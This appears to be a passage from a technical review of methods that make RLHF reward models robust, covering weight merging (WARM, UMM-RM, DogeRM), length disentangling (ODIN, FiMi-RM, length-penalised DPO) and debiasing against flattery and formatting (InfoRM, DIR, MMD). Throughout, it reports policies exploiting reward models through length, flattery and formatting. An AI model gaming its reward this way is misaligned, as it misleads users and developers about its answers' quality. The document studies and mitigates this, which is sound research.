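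One best-of-n test drew 8 summaries from a PaLM policy for each of 15,000 posts, and the other drew 1,000 summaries from a T5 policy for each of 1,000 posts. Both tests were run with clean labels and with 25% of the labels swapped. By control score, the merged models consistently did better than the two best single reward models and better than averaging those two models' scores. Merging six models did better than merging two.

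The gains were modest. With the T5 policy, the advantage over the most accurate single model was at most about 0.35 points with clean labels and 0.6 with swapped ones, on control scores that ranged from roughly 3 to 7. When scored by the large model, the summaries chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. The other reward models also beat random choice easily, but each won less than half of its comparisons with the six-model merge.

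When reward models were used singly, with clean labels and the T5 policy, the second most accurate one chose better summaries than the most accurate one. This repeats a finding by Coste and colleagues. Merging several good reward models avoids having to choose one.

The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the policies with a modified version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and used a KL weight of 0.003 with clean labels. The control score rose and then collapsed, as in other studies of overoptimisation. Merging more reward models raised the score and postponed the collapse but did not prevent it. Averaging the scores of two models protected less against overoptimisation than merging the same two. Merging all ten models delayed the collapse further than merging six but did not improve the best result, perhaps because the four additional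 models were less accurate.

In WARM's best-known result, summaries from a policy trained for 3,500 steps with six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against those from a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. The first policy also beat the policy from before reinforcement learning 99.8% of the time, the highest rate of any policy in the study.

The 79.4% figure measures the judge's preferences, not people's. The judge had also supplied the training labels, so its own biases count as quality, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment. The figure also compares six reward models with one, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from merging and how much from using more models. Testing an ensemble of six would have separated the two effects, but the researchers limited score averaging to two models because of the computation it requires. They also did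 not test the minimum or the variance penalty, which had worked better than the mean with noisy labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

### Biases that every run learns

In the argument for WARM, a feature's presence in every run is a sign that it is useful. But models trained on the same preference pairs can also share a bias, such as scoring longer responses higher. In the simplified model, p is then 1 and merging leaves the bias at full strength.

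Merging could even make such a bias more influential. Suppose all six runs learn to reward length, only three learn to recognise a subtle sign of accuracy, and the two features are equally strong in the runs that learn them. Averaging the scores gives length a weight of 1 and the sign of accuracy a weight of 0.5. Merging gives them weights of 1 and 0.25, so length counts four times as much as the sign of accuracy instead of twice as much. No experiment has measured this effect in WARM, but it follows from the same formula as the claimed benefit. The situation is plausible because Singhal and colleagues found that reward models pick up length more easily than quality.

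The experiment with swapped labels cannot settle the matter, because random swaps do not imitate a consistent bias among annotators.

Ramé and colleagues concede that WARM does not remove all the biases in the preference data. If each reward model relies mainly on summary length, they write, the merged model will probably do so too. They suggest combining WARM with other methods, such as retraining the last layer of the network. *Rewarded soups* (2023), an earlier paper led by Ramé, had similarly concluded that averaging policies trained on the same reward reduces the accidental differences between them but cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. An experiment on image captions confirmed this.

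Developers could make biases less uniform by merging reward models trained on data from different groups of annotators. Ramé and colleagues proposed this as an extension but did not test it. This merging would help only if the groups had different biases.

Merging also discards the disagreement between the models, because a merged model gives only one score. Ramé and colleagues note that Eisenstein and colleagues often found the plain mean to be about as good as rules that penalise disagreement, so the loss may matter little during training, but it matters more for monitoring. A developer could keep the separate reward models and occasionally run them on a sample of the policy's answers, which would recover the disagreement signal with a fraction of the compute an ensemble needs.

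### Merging experts inside one reward model

WARM needs a complete training run for every model it merges. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the different versions inside a single reward model. They make eight copies of each feed-forward block they expand, a part of a language model's layer that processes one token at a time. The copies, called experts, start out identical. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. A small network called a router selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token. The output of the layer for a token u is

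h(u) = α · F₀(u) + (1 − α) · Σ πₑ · Fₑ(u)

Here F₀ is the shared expert, Fₑ are the selected experts, and the router's weights πₑ add up to 1. The researchers set α to 0.75.

After training the model on preference pairs, the researchers merge the eight experts back into one block. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and the other seven divide the remaining 0.25. These seven weights start equal, at about 0.036 each, and the researchers then adjust them for up to 200 steps on 1,000 preference pairs. The adjustment is probably slight, because at their learning rate of 0.0001 an optimiser such as Adam would move each underlying parameter by only about 0.02, leaving the seven weights within a few per cent of one another. The 1,000 pairs also come from the reward model's own training data, so they are a poor test of which experts have memorised errors.

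Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO on AlpacaFarm instructions and measured overoptimisation with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the gold score collapsed under an ordinary reward model. Under UMM-RM, the gold score rose higher before declining, and it ended well above the score under the ordinary model. When the router had selected four or six experts, UMM-RM also generally scored higher than their versions of WARM and the score ensembles.

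They then had GPT-4.1 nano compare the policies' answers. The table gives the results for the version with six selected experts, in per cent.

| Opponent | UMM-RM wins | Ties | UMM-RM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 36.4 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
| Single reward model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Ensemble of four, mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Ensemble of four, minimum | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Ensemble of four, variance penalty | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

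The version with four selected experts won 11.8% of comparisons against the mean ensemble and lost 17.1%. The best version improved only modestly on the policy before PPO.

UMM-RM uses less computing time than the ensemble. It took about two hours to train, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four for the ensemble. It scored a batch of answers in 382 milliseconds, the same as the single model, while the ensemble took 1,544. The eight-expert model took 914 milliseconds without merging.

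The evidence that merging itself prevents overoptimisation is less clear. With six selected experts, the merged model reached a higher peak gold score than the unmerged one but then declined, while the unmerged model's gold score generally kept rising. With four experts, the merged model's gold score rose earlier and then stayed fairly stable. With α at 0.1, the policy clearly exploited the reward model, and at 0.9 the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tried. Setting α to 0.75 gave the highest peak, but 0.5 gave the best score at the end of training.

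The baselines were also weak. In a separate accuracy test on a helpfulness dataset, the ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter reward model ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, while UMM-RM ranked 57.6% correctly. The gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may share their biases. Fu and Xue note that methods such as WARM remain vulnerable when the reward models have similar biases. The same objection applies to UMM-RM, because its experts are all trained on one dataset within one network.

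### When merging helps and when it hurts

Merging can make some kinds of reward model worse. Lou and colleagues, whose URM reward model predicts a distribution of scores, merged the weights from two training runs for each of three versions and tested the results on RewardBench. A version that does not predict a distribution improved slightly, and the version that learns from randomly drawn scores improved substantially. The version trained to fit the distribution of ratings, which gives the more useful uncertainty estimates, became worse.

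The researchers suggest that merging adds noise to the weights, and that training with random scores makes a model robust to such noise. They merged only one pair of runs per version, so chance may explain part of the difference. They then used merging only for the version it helped. Some of that version's lead on RewardBench may therefore come from merging rather than from its loss function.

Merging can also add knowledge that a reward model lacks. In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a general reward model with language models specialised in mathematics or code. The specialised models had never learned to score answers, but they came from the same pretrained base as the reward model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. The merged network kept the original reward head, and its other layers were a weighted average of the two models, with 35% from the specialised model.

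| | Original reward model | Merged with MAmmoTH (mathematics) | Merged with a code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | 68.2 | 85.2 | 71.8 |
| RewardBench, code | 78.9 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat questions | 47.6 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| Best-of-16, school mathematics problems | 35.3 | 40.5 | not tested |
| Best-of-16, programming tasks | 17.2 | not tested | 17.2 |

All the figures are percentages of correct choices or correct answers. The gain on mathematics was large, and a reward model based on Mistral improved even more, from 55 to 85%. But the gain was smaller when the reward models had to choose among 16 answers, and there was none on the programming tasks, where few of the available answers were right. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 2 to 3 points. Performance also dropped when the specialised model's share of the mix was large, and Lin and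 colleagues recommend a share of 20 to 50%.

Improving a reward model's mathematical ability can stop it from rewarding wrong solutions, but it does not correct a bias towards long or flattering answers. Lin and colleagues state that their method does not eliminate the reward model's inherent biases. They did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, so they could not observe whether a policy would exploit the merged model less.

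A study of image generators shows that merging does not always preserve knowledge. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on human preferences made reward models worse at counting objects and recognising how they are arranged. One popular reward model scored 76.5% on the study's tests of visual understanding, while its base model scored 89.4%. The researchers tried to restore the lost ability in a smaller reward model of their own by averaging its weights with those of its base model.

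At intermediate mixing weights, accuracy on human preferences was above a straight line drawn between the two models' scores, as linear mode connectivity requires, but the unmerged reward model was still the most accurate. Visual understanding was below the line, and was especially poor when the reward model's share was small. Su and colleagues point out that linear mode connectivity concerns only the task on which a model was fine-tuned, not its other abilities. The result does not contradict WARM, because they merged one reward model with its base rather than several reward models with one another, but it shows that a shared base does not guarantee that a merge will work.

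### Merging in released models

At least one widely used family of language models, Google DeepMind's open-weight Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters), was trained with merged reward models. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), its reinforcement learning used improved versions of WARM and of two related methods, and the rewards came partly from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. For code and mathematics, the developers also used rewards from running programs and from known solutions, which do not depend on a reward model.

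The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does not explain how WARM was improved or how many reward models went into each average. Its ablations, experiments that vary one part of a system at a time, concern the architecture and vision. Human raters scored Gemma 3 far higher than Gemma 2 in blind comparisons, but so much else had changed between the two that the improvement cannot be credited to merging. Gemma 3 does show that merging is practical in a large training pipeline, where running several reward models on every answer would take much more computation. The report does not measure how much bias merging removes.

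## Separating length from quality with a second reward head

Averaging scores or weights does not remove a length bias that every reward model has learned. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a separate reward head to capture the bias, then removes that head before optimising the policy.

### The losses that separate the heads

An ODIN reward model has one shared network and two linear reward heads that take the same features as input. One head computes a quality score, r_Q, and the other computes a length score, r_L. Training requires only the usual preference pairs and each answer's token count.

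The first part of the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores:

ranking loss = −log σ( [r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺)] − [r_Q(y⁻) + r_L(y⁻)] )

This loss does not determine what each head learns, because points can move from one head to the other without changing the sum. A second part assigns the roles:

length loss = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

L is the number of tokens in an answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss is lowest, at −1, when the length head's score correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's score does not correlate with it. Because of the absolute value, a quality head that favours short answers incurs the same penalty as one that favours long answers. A correlation requires many answers, so Chen and colleagues compute it over each training batch, once for the chosen answers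 and once for the rejected ones.

A third part pushes the heads' weight vectors, w_Q and w_L, towards a right angle:

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

When the two heads' weight vectors are orthogonal, the heads use different directions in the network's features. Their scores can still be correlated because the features themselves may be correlated, so the length loss is still necessary.

A quality head with weights of zero would satisfy both penalties without learning anything. Halving its weights would also halve the orthogonality loss without changing the angle between the two heads' weight vectors. Chen and colleagues therefore use weight normalisation, which divides each weight vector by its norm. Training can then change the vector's direction but not shrink it to zero.

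The total loss is

ranking loss + λ_L · (length loss on chosen answers + length loss on rejected answers) + λ_O · orthogonality loss

with both weights, λ_L and λ_O, set to 1. After training, the policy is optimised against r_Q alone, at the same cost as with an ordinary reward model.

### One pair through both heads

Suppose an annotator prefers a 200-token answer to a 100-token one, and the two heads give these scores:

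| Answer | Quality head | Length head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 200 tokens | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Rejected, 100 tokens | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The sums differ by 1 point, which gives a ranking loss of 0.31. The length head contributes 0.6 points of that gap, so without it the chosen answer leads by only 0.4 points.

Suppose the quality scores stay the same but the chosen answer is the shorter one. Its sum is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, while the rejected answer's sum is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The model ranks the pair wrongly, and the loss rises to 0.80. The gradient with respect to the gap is 0.55, compared with 0.27 for the first pair. If the quality head alone predicted the labels, the gradient would be 0.40 in both cases.

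When the longer answer wins, the length head already accounts for part of the preference, so the quality head learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. This counteracts the pattern that Singhal and colleagues found in ordinary reward models, where easy pairs in which the longer answer won shaped the score.

### Results at equal length

Chen and colleagues trained their reward models on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Both the reward models and the policies started from Vicuna-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares an ordinary reward model with two versions of ODIN on held-out pairs.

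| | Ordinary | ODIN without orthogonality loss | Full ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and length (Kendall) | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where annotators chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where annotators chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

Full ODIN's Pearson correlation with length was −0.03. Removing almost all of the correlation lowered overall accuracy by less than a point, even though annotators had chosen the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

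Chen and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's second network with the reward for the policy's most likely answer. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna-7B's. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, they plotted each policy's score against its average answer length and compared the best scores at equal length.

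Policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the ordinary reward model at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, with both algorithms. Vicuna-7B itself averaged 220 tokens. The ordinary reward model was given a larger hyperparameter search, which included capping the reward and subtracting a penalty for each token. Keeping the best of many runs raises a method's reported score, so the larger search makes ODIN's lead more convincing. The token penalty alone improved results with the ordinary reward model, but less than ODIN did.

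In one example, a user asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN-trained policy gave the correct sum in 18 tokens. A policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty also gave it, but took 69 tokens and added an offer of further help.

Eight college students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths. They judged answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and each comparison received at least three ratings. The students preferred the ODIN-trained policy at all three lengths, by a wider margin for longer answers. The study was small, and the students were told to value brevity, although matching the average lengths should limit the effect of that instruction.

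Other researchers have had mixed results with ODIN. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used it to label training data for direct preference optimisation of Gemma-2-9b-it. Compared with an ordinary reward model, ODIN raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 48.3%. The unadjusted win rate fell from 41.1% to 37.1%, as the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,559 characters.

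*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two other re-implementations, neither of which improved on an ordinary reward model. In the first, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%, but its answers averaged 206 tokens against the other policy's 261, so the comparison did not control for length. In the second, ODIN lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%. That policy did worse than its own starting point, which suggests the training run may simply have failed.

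### Why near-zero correlation can leave a preference for longer answers

Where annotators chose the shorter answer, ODIN matched their choice only 45.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so the two accuracy figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. ODIN's scores had almost no correlation with length, but they still favoured the longer answer in a pair nearly as often as the ordinary model's did.

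Both results can hold because the correlation runs across different prompts, while a ranking compares two answers to the same prompt. Consider these four scores:

| Prompt | Answer length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.0 |
| First | 200 | 2.0 |
| Second | 300 | 0.5 |
| Second | 400 | 1.5 |

On each prompt, the longer answer scores one point higher, yet the correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero. The lower scores for the second prompt cancel the preference for length within each pair.

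ODIN's training loss permits this kind of cancellation. A reward model can reduce its correlation with length by lowering all its scores by the same amount on a prompt that tends to receive long answers, which changes neither the rankings within pairs nor the ranking loss. The length loss also treats chosen and rejected answers separately instead of comparing them within each pair. Correlating the score gap within each pair with the length gap would avoid the problem, because lowering both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. Chen and colleagues' results do not show how much of the cancellation in ODIN happens this way.

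An accuracy below 50% on these pairs does not prove bias either, because wrong labels could also cause it. Suppose that a random quarter of the labels are wrong. For longer answers to win 66% of the labels, they must then be better in 82% of the pairs. Most of the labels that favour a shorter answer are therefore mistakes, and a perfect judge of quality would agree with only 40% of them. But if annotators simply like long answers, the same accuracy would be a sign of a bias that ODIN has failed to remove.

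Correlation can also miss a bias that does not follow a straight line. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and score is zero, but the reward model still gives the 100-token answer a higher score than the 50-token one.

### Fitting the length bias with a curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this last problem with a method called FiMi-RM. It has three stages:

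1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train a small second network that receives only the answer's length and outputs a score. Its loss rewards a high correlation with the reward model's score, so it learns the shape of the length bias.
3. Continue training the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on its correlation with the small network's output. The two networks take turns, with eight training steps each, so the curve can follow changes in the bias.

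In the example with scores of 0, 1 and 0, the small network could learn the whole curve, and the penalty would then act on it. On real data, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly.

Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with ODIN on dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, where the longer answer was chosen in 58% of test pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

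| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer chosen | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter chosen | Gemma2-9B, longer chosen | Gemma2-9B, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8 | 59.0 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

ODIN again closed only part of the gap, while FiMi-RM nearly eliminated it on Gemma. On each base model, the four methods were within about 1.5 points of each other in overall accuracy. Closing the gap completely is not necessarily the right target. By these figures, FiMi-RM with Gemma scored the longer answer higher in about 54% of pairs, which is less often than annotators chose it. It may have corrected for some of the annotators' own bias, or it may have overcorrected.

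The selected answers did improve. When each Gemma-based reward model chose the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 62.9% for the ordinary model, 63.5% for ODIN and 66.7% for FiMi-RM. FiMi-RM also had the highest unadjusted win rate, even though its chosen answers averaged 123 tokens, compared with 179 for the ordinary model. With Qwen, FiMi-RM's length-adjusted lead over ODIN was only 1.2 points. Zhao and colleagues did not test the method with PPO.

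### A small model that absorbs the bias

Before ODIN, Shen and colleagues separated length from quality using two networks instead of two heads. Their method, a product of experts, multiplies the preference odds from a large model and a small one. If the large model gives the chosen answer odds of 3 to 2 and the small one gives it 2 to 1, the combined odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding score gaps, so the small model has the same role as ODIN's length head. The researchers train both models together and discard the small one before PPO.

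Nothing in the loss refers to length. The method relies on the small model to learn simple patterns because it has fewer parameters than the main model (560 million compared with 7 billion) and a higher learning rate. The method also adds random noise to the small model's input, which obscures the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact.

The size limit matters because a more capable "bias-only" model can learn about quality too. The accuracy of bias-only models from the BLOOMZ family rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. In Zhao and colleagues' test data, which come from the same collection of dialogues, always picking the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time. The largest bias-only model had therefore probably learned more than length, and discarding it could also remove some knowledge of quality.

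In one set of PPO runs, answers grew by about 14% from the starting policy under the product-of-experts reward model, compared with a third under an ordinary one. A policy trained against the small bias-only model wrote answers almost as long as those of the ordinary model's policy, which supports the claim that the small model had learned length. Human judges preferred the product-of-experts policy to the ordinary one 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and GPT-4 preferred it 59.6% of the time.

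The main model kept much of its length bias. Across three base models, its Pearson correlation with length fell by only 16 to 24%, for example from 0.39 to 0.30. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the bias but may not eliminate it.

### A length term without a reward model

In direct preference optimisation, a developer has nowhere to attach a second head. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual KL-penalised objective and subtract α points of reward for each token. Solving for the best policy and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a new loss:

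loss = −log σ( m + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

Here m is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected answers, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. With α = 0.01 and m = 0, a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one has a predicted probability of 0.62, so the gradient is 0.38. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the gradient is 0.62. As with ODIN, the policy learns more from pairs where the shorter answer was chosen. But the developer sets the strength of the length term, whereas ODIN learns it from the data.

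Park and colleagues tested the loss on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Chosen answers in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones (an average of 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for dialogue), but ordinary direct preference optimisation produced answers about twice as long as those in the data.

The length term removed most of this growth. At matched average length, a policy with the length term and a weak KL penalty had a higher win rate than one with only a strong KL penalty, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Because the KL penalties also differed, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the length term.

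Park and colleagues found no significant change in win rate at a fixed KL weight. *Reward Bias Substitution* disputes this for summaries, where the win rate at the weakest KL penalty fell from about 56% to 45%. With 256 answers per policy, that drop is about 2.5 standard errors, although GPT-4's own bias toward longer answers may explain part of it.

The implicit rewards had little or no correlation with length on the preference data, but on the trained policies' own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward, even with the length term. Chen and colleagues measured ODIN's near-zero correlation with length on an audit distribution, so it may also not hold on the answers a trained policy produces.

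### How much length to remove

All these methods require developers to identify the bias in advance and have a way to measure it. ODIN, FiMi-RM and Park and colleagues' loss use the token count directly. Shen and colleagues do not, but they designed the small model's noisy input with length in mind and judged success partly by answer length. A program can count tokens exactly, but measuring a property such as flattery requires a judgement about meaning. Park and colleagues list the need for an explicit penalty as a limitation of their approach.

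Even with an exact measurement, developers have to decide how much of the preference for length is a mistake. A longer answer can include a missing step, a second example or an important exception. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) estimates the information in an answer using conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and reports that this estimate grows with length, although unpredictable text is not always useful.

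The effects of length and quality are hard to separate in experiments with human judges. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then generated new versions in which the weaker answer was longer, and asked the same annotators to judge again. They concluded that even this could not isolate length bias, because the longer versions might include more useful analysis and rewriting could change quality in other ways.

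If quality and length are related, removing all correlation with length also removes some information about quality. If true quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95, with true quality. If the first correlation is 0.5, the limit is 0.87. The average loss may be modest, but it can be much larger on prompts that call for a detailed answer. Length-adjusted win rates do not show whether this loss matters, because the adjustment also removes the effect of length. The loss is one possible explanation for ODIN's results on Gemma-2-9b-it, where the adjusted win rate rose and the unadjusted one fell.

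A later method, ALBM, keeps the length head and varies its influence with the prompt:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

A network learns the weight w(x), which can be high for a request for a detailed explanation and low for a simple factual question. ODIN corresponds to a weight of zero on every prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons with an ordinary reward model's policy and lost 28%. Its responses averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary model's policy. In the same experiment, the re-implemented ODIN lost slightly more comparisons than it won. The result comes from a single training run, but it fits the view that ODIN removed some useful length along with the padding.

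## Separating sycophancy, formatting and unlabelled biases during training

ODIN relies on length being easy to identify and count. Several methods extend disentangled training to biases that are harder to measure, such as flattery, and to biases developers have never thought to look for. These methods differ in how much developers must know about the bias beforehand and in the assumptions that replace that knowledge.

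### Why data alone cannot identify a bias

Removing a bias would be easy if one of a reward model's internal features held quality and another held flattery, but a collection of answers does not determine such a split. Suppose that quality q and flattery f vary independently and both follow a standard normal distribution. Then the two mixtures

(q + f)/√2 and (q − f)/√2

are also independent and also follow a standard normal distribution. A network that had learned the mixtures would describe the answers exactly as well as one that had learned q and f. Deleting one mixture would leave the other, which is still half quality and half flattery. As Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, point out, hidden variables are in general impossible to recover from observations without further assumptions, even when they are independent.

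Preference labels help separate quality from bias only if the two do not always vary together. Liu and colleagues prove in *RRM* that ordinary reward training cannot always determine whether a bias influences the labels. Their proof uses the extreme case of perfect correlation. For example, if the gap in flattery equals the gap in quality in every training pair, a reward model that counts quality twice, one that counts quality and flattery once each, and one that counts flattery twice all fit the labels equally well. If the policy later writes an answer that is 3 points more flattering but no better, the three models raise its score by 0, 3 and 6 points respectively.

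With a weaker correlation, enough data would show how much each feature contributes to the labels. But if annotators like flattery, it does contribute, and nothing in the labels marks that as a mistake.

### Limiting the information behind the score

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, compute the score from a compressed summary of the answer. For each feature in the summary, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Training draws a random value from that normal distribution, and a small network turns the draws into a score. The loss is

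Bradley–Terry loss + β · (KL for the chosen answer + KL for the rejected answer)

The KL divergence here compares each summary with a standard normal distribution. For one feature it equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²). A feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every answer adds nothing to this penalty and carries no information. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is precise but adds 3.8 nats. Training keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

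Developers can use the compression penalty without naming a bias, but it applies to all information alike. The reward model may keep a flattering phrase that predicts the labels well enough to outweigh the penalty, and discard a subtle sign of accuracy that does not. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that compression cannot guarantee that a bias is removed unless the biased attribute itself is constrained.

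Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation modelled on Coste and colleagues' experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold score eventually fell during PPO against an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, but it kept rising with InfoRM, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Those wrong labels were random, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, and did not imitate a shared bias.

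Developers can also use the compressed features to detect overoptimisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an answer's features lie from those of the initial policy's answers, relative to the usual spread of the initial policy's features. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further away than the others. Developers can calculate this distance without a gold reward model, although the comparison with GPT-4's judgements would not reveal hacks that GPT-4 missed.

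Compression may remove information about quality along with noise. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, took correct solutions to mathematics problems and changed only the final answer to a wrong one. An ordinary reward model lowered its score for 65% of the solutions, but InfoRM did so for only 29%. Training a policy with PPO against InfoRM reduced its accuracy on the MATH test from 53% to 25%. The policy often cut its solutions short and did not give the final answer in the required format. The researchers used InfoRM's recommended settings, which may compress too strongly for mathematics.

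### Removing information about a named bias

Li and colleagues target the bias directly with a method called DIR. Each preference pair needs an additional label, such as which answer is longer or which one flatters the user. A small classifier tries to predict this label from the difference between the two answers' internal features. The reward model's loss is

Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (A − B)

A is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to each pair's own bias label, and B is the average it gives to labels taken from across the batch. Suppose there are two labels, each on half the pairs, and the classifier gives the right one a probability of 90%. Then A is −0.11, B is −1.20 and the penalty is 1.10λ. If the features contain no information about the bias, the classifier can do no better than chance, so A equals B and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between the classifier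 and the reward model, as it does between the two networks in FiMi-RM. The classifier can detect relationships that a correlation would miss.

To test DIR on flattery, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the training pairs. In the settings below, that answer was the chosen one in 70% of those pairs and the rejected one in the rest. They then tested the reward models on ordinary pairs and on pairs in which the rejected answer began with the phrase. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

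| Training pairs with the phrase | Test pairs | Ordinary | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No phrase | 85.2 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| 20% | Phrase on rejected answer | 83.1 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| 80% | No phrase | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| 80% | Phrase on rejected answer | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

When the phrase appeared in 80% of the training pairs, the ordinary reward model lost 6.7 points to flattery and DIR lost only 1. When it appeared in 20%, InfoRM was less affected by flattery than DIR, even though InfoRM had no bias labels.

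The effect was larger in a formatting test. The researchers took 71,600 preference pairs and added false ones that labelled a formatted answer as better than a plain version of the same answer. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the data, and pairs with lists 1.4%. The ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. The right target is 50% because both versions had the same content. The target is rarely so clear with natural answers.

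Li and colleagues ran both tests on fixed pairs. They trained policies with PPO only for the length version of DIR. That version's policy wrote answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. Yet the reward model's correlation with length on a standard test had fallen only from 0.53 to 0.47.

### Matching scores across values of a named bias

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the idea that a score should stay the same if only the biased attribute of an answer changes. Checking this directly would require two versions of each answer, and it is hard to halve an answer's length without changing anything else. The researchers therefore impose a weaker condition, that answers with different values of the attribute have the same distribution of scores. They sort answers into bins by the attribute and add a penalty for every two bins:

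λ · Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two bins in the average value of any function from a family of smooth functions. Like DIR's classifier, it can detect nonlinear relationships.

This condition can conflict with quality. In their flattery test, Wang and colleagues planted "Yes, you are right." in the chosen answer of 80% of the pairs and in the rejected answer of the other 20%. A perfect reward model that ignored the phrase and gave every chosen answer 1 point and every rejected answer 0 would give an average of 0.8 points to answers with the phrase and 0.2 to answers without it. The method would therefore penalize this model even though it has no bias. A second version of the method, called conditional, compares the bins separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones, so it would not penalize the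 perfect model.

Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 policies using PPO, then drew 50 answers to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of the prompts. The figure was 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one, the order expected from the calculation above.

The measure is lenient, because a prompt does not count if even one answer to it lacks the phrase. If the phrase appeared at random in 95% of all answers, only about 8% of prompts would count. The user in the training prompts also suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is true. The result shows that the penalty can stop a policy from overusing a phrase, but not that it stops a policy from agreeing with users who are wrong.

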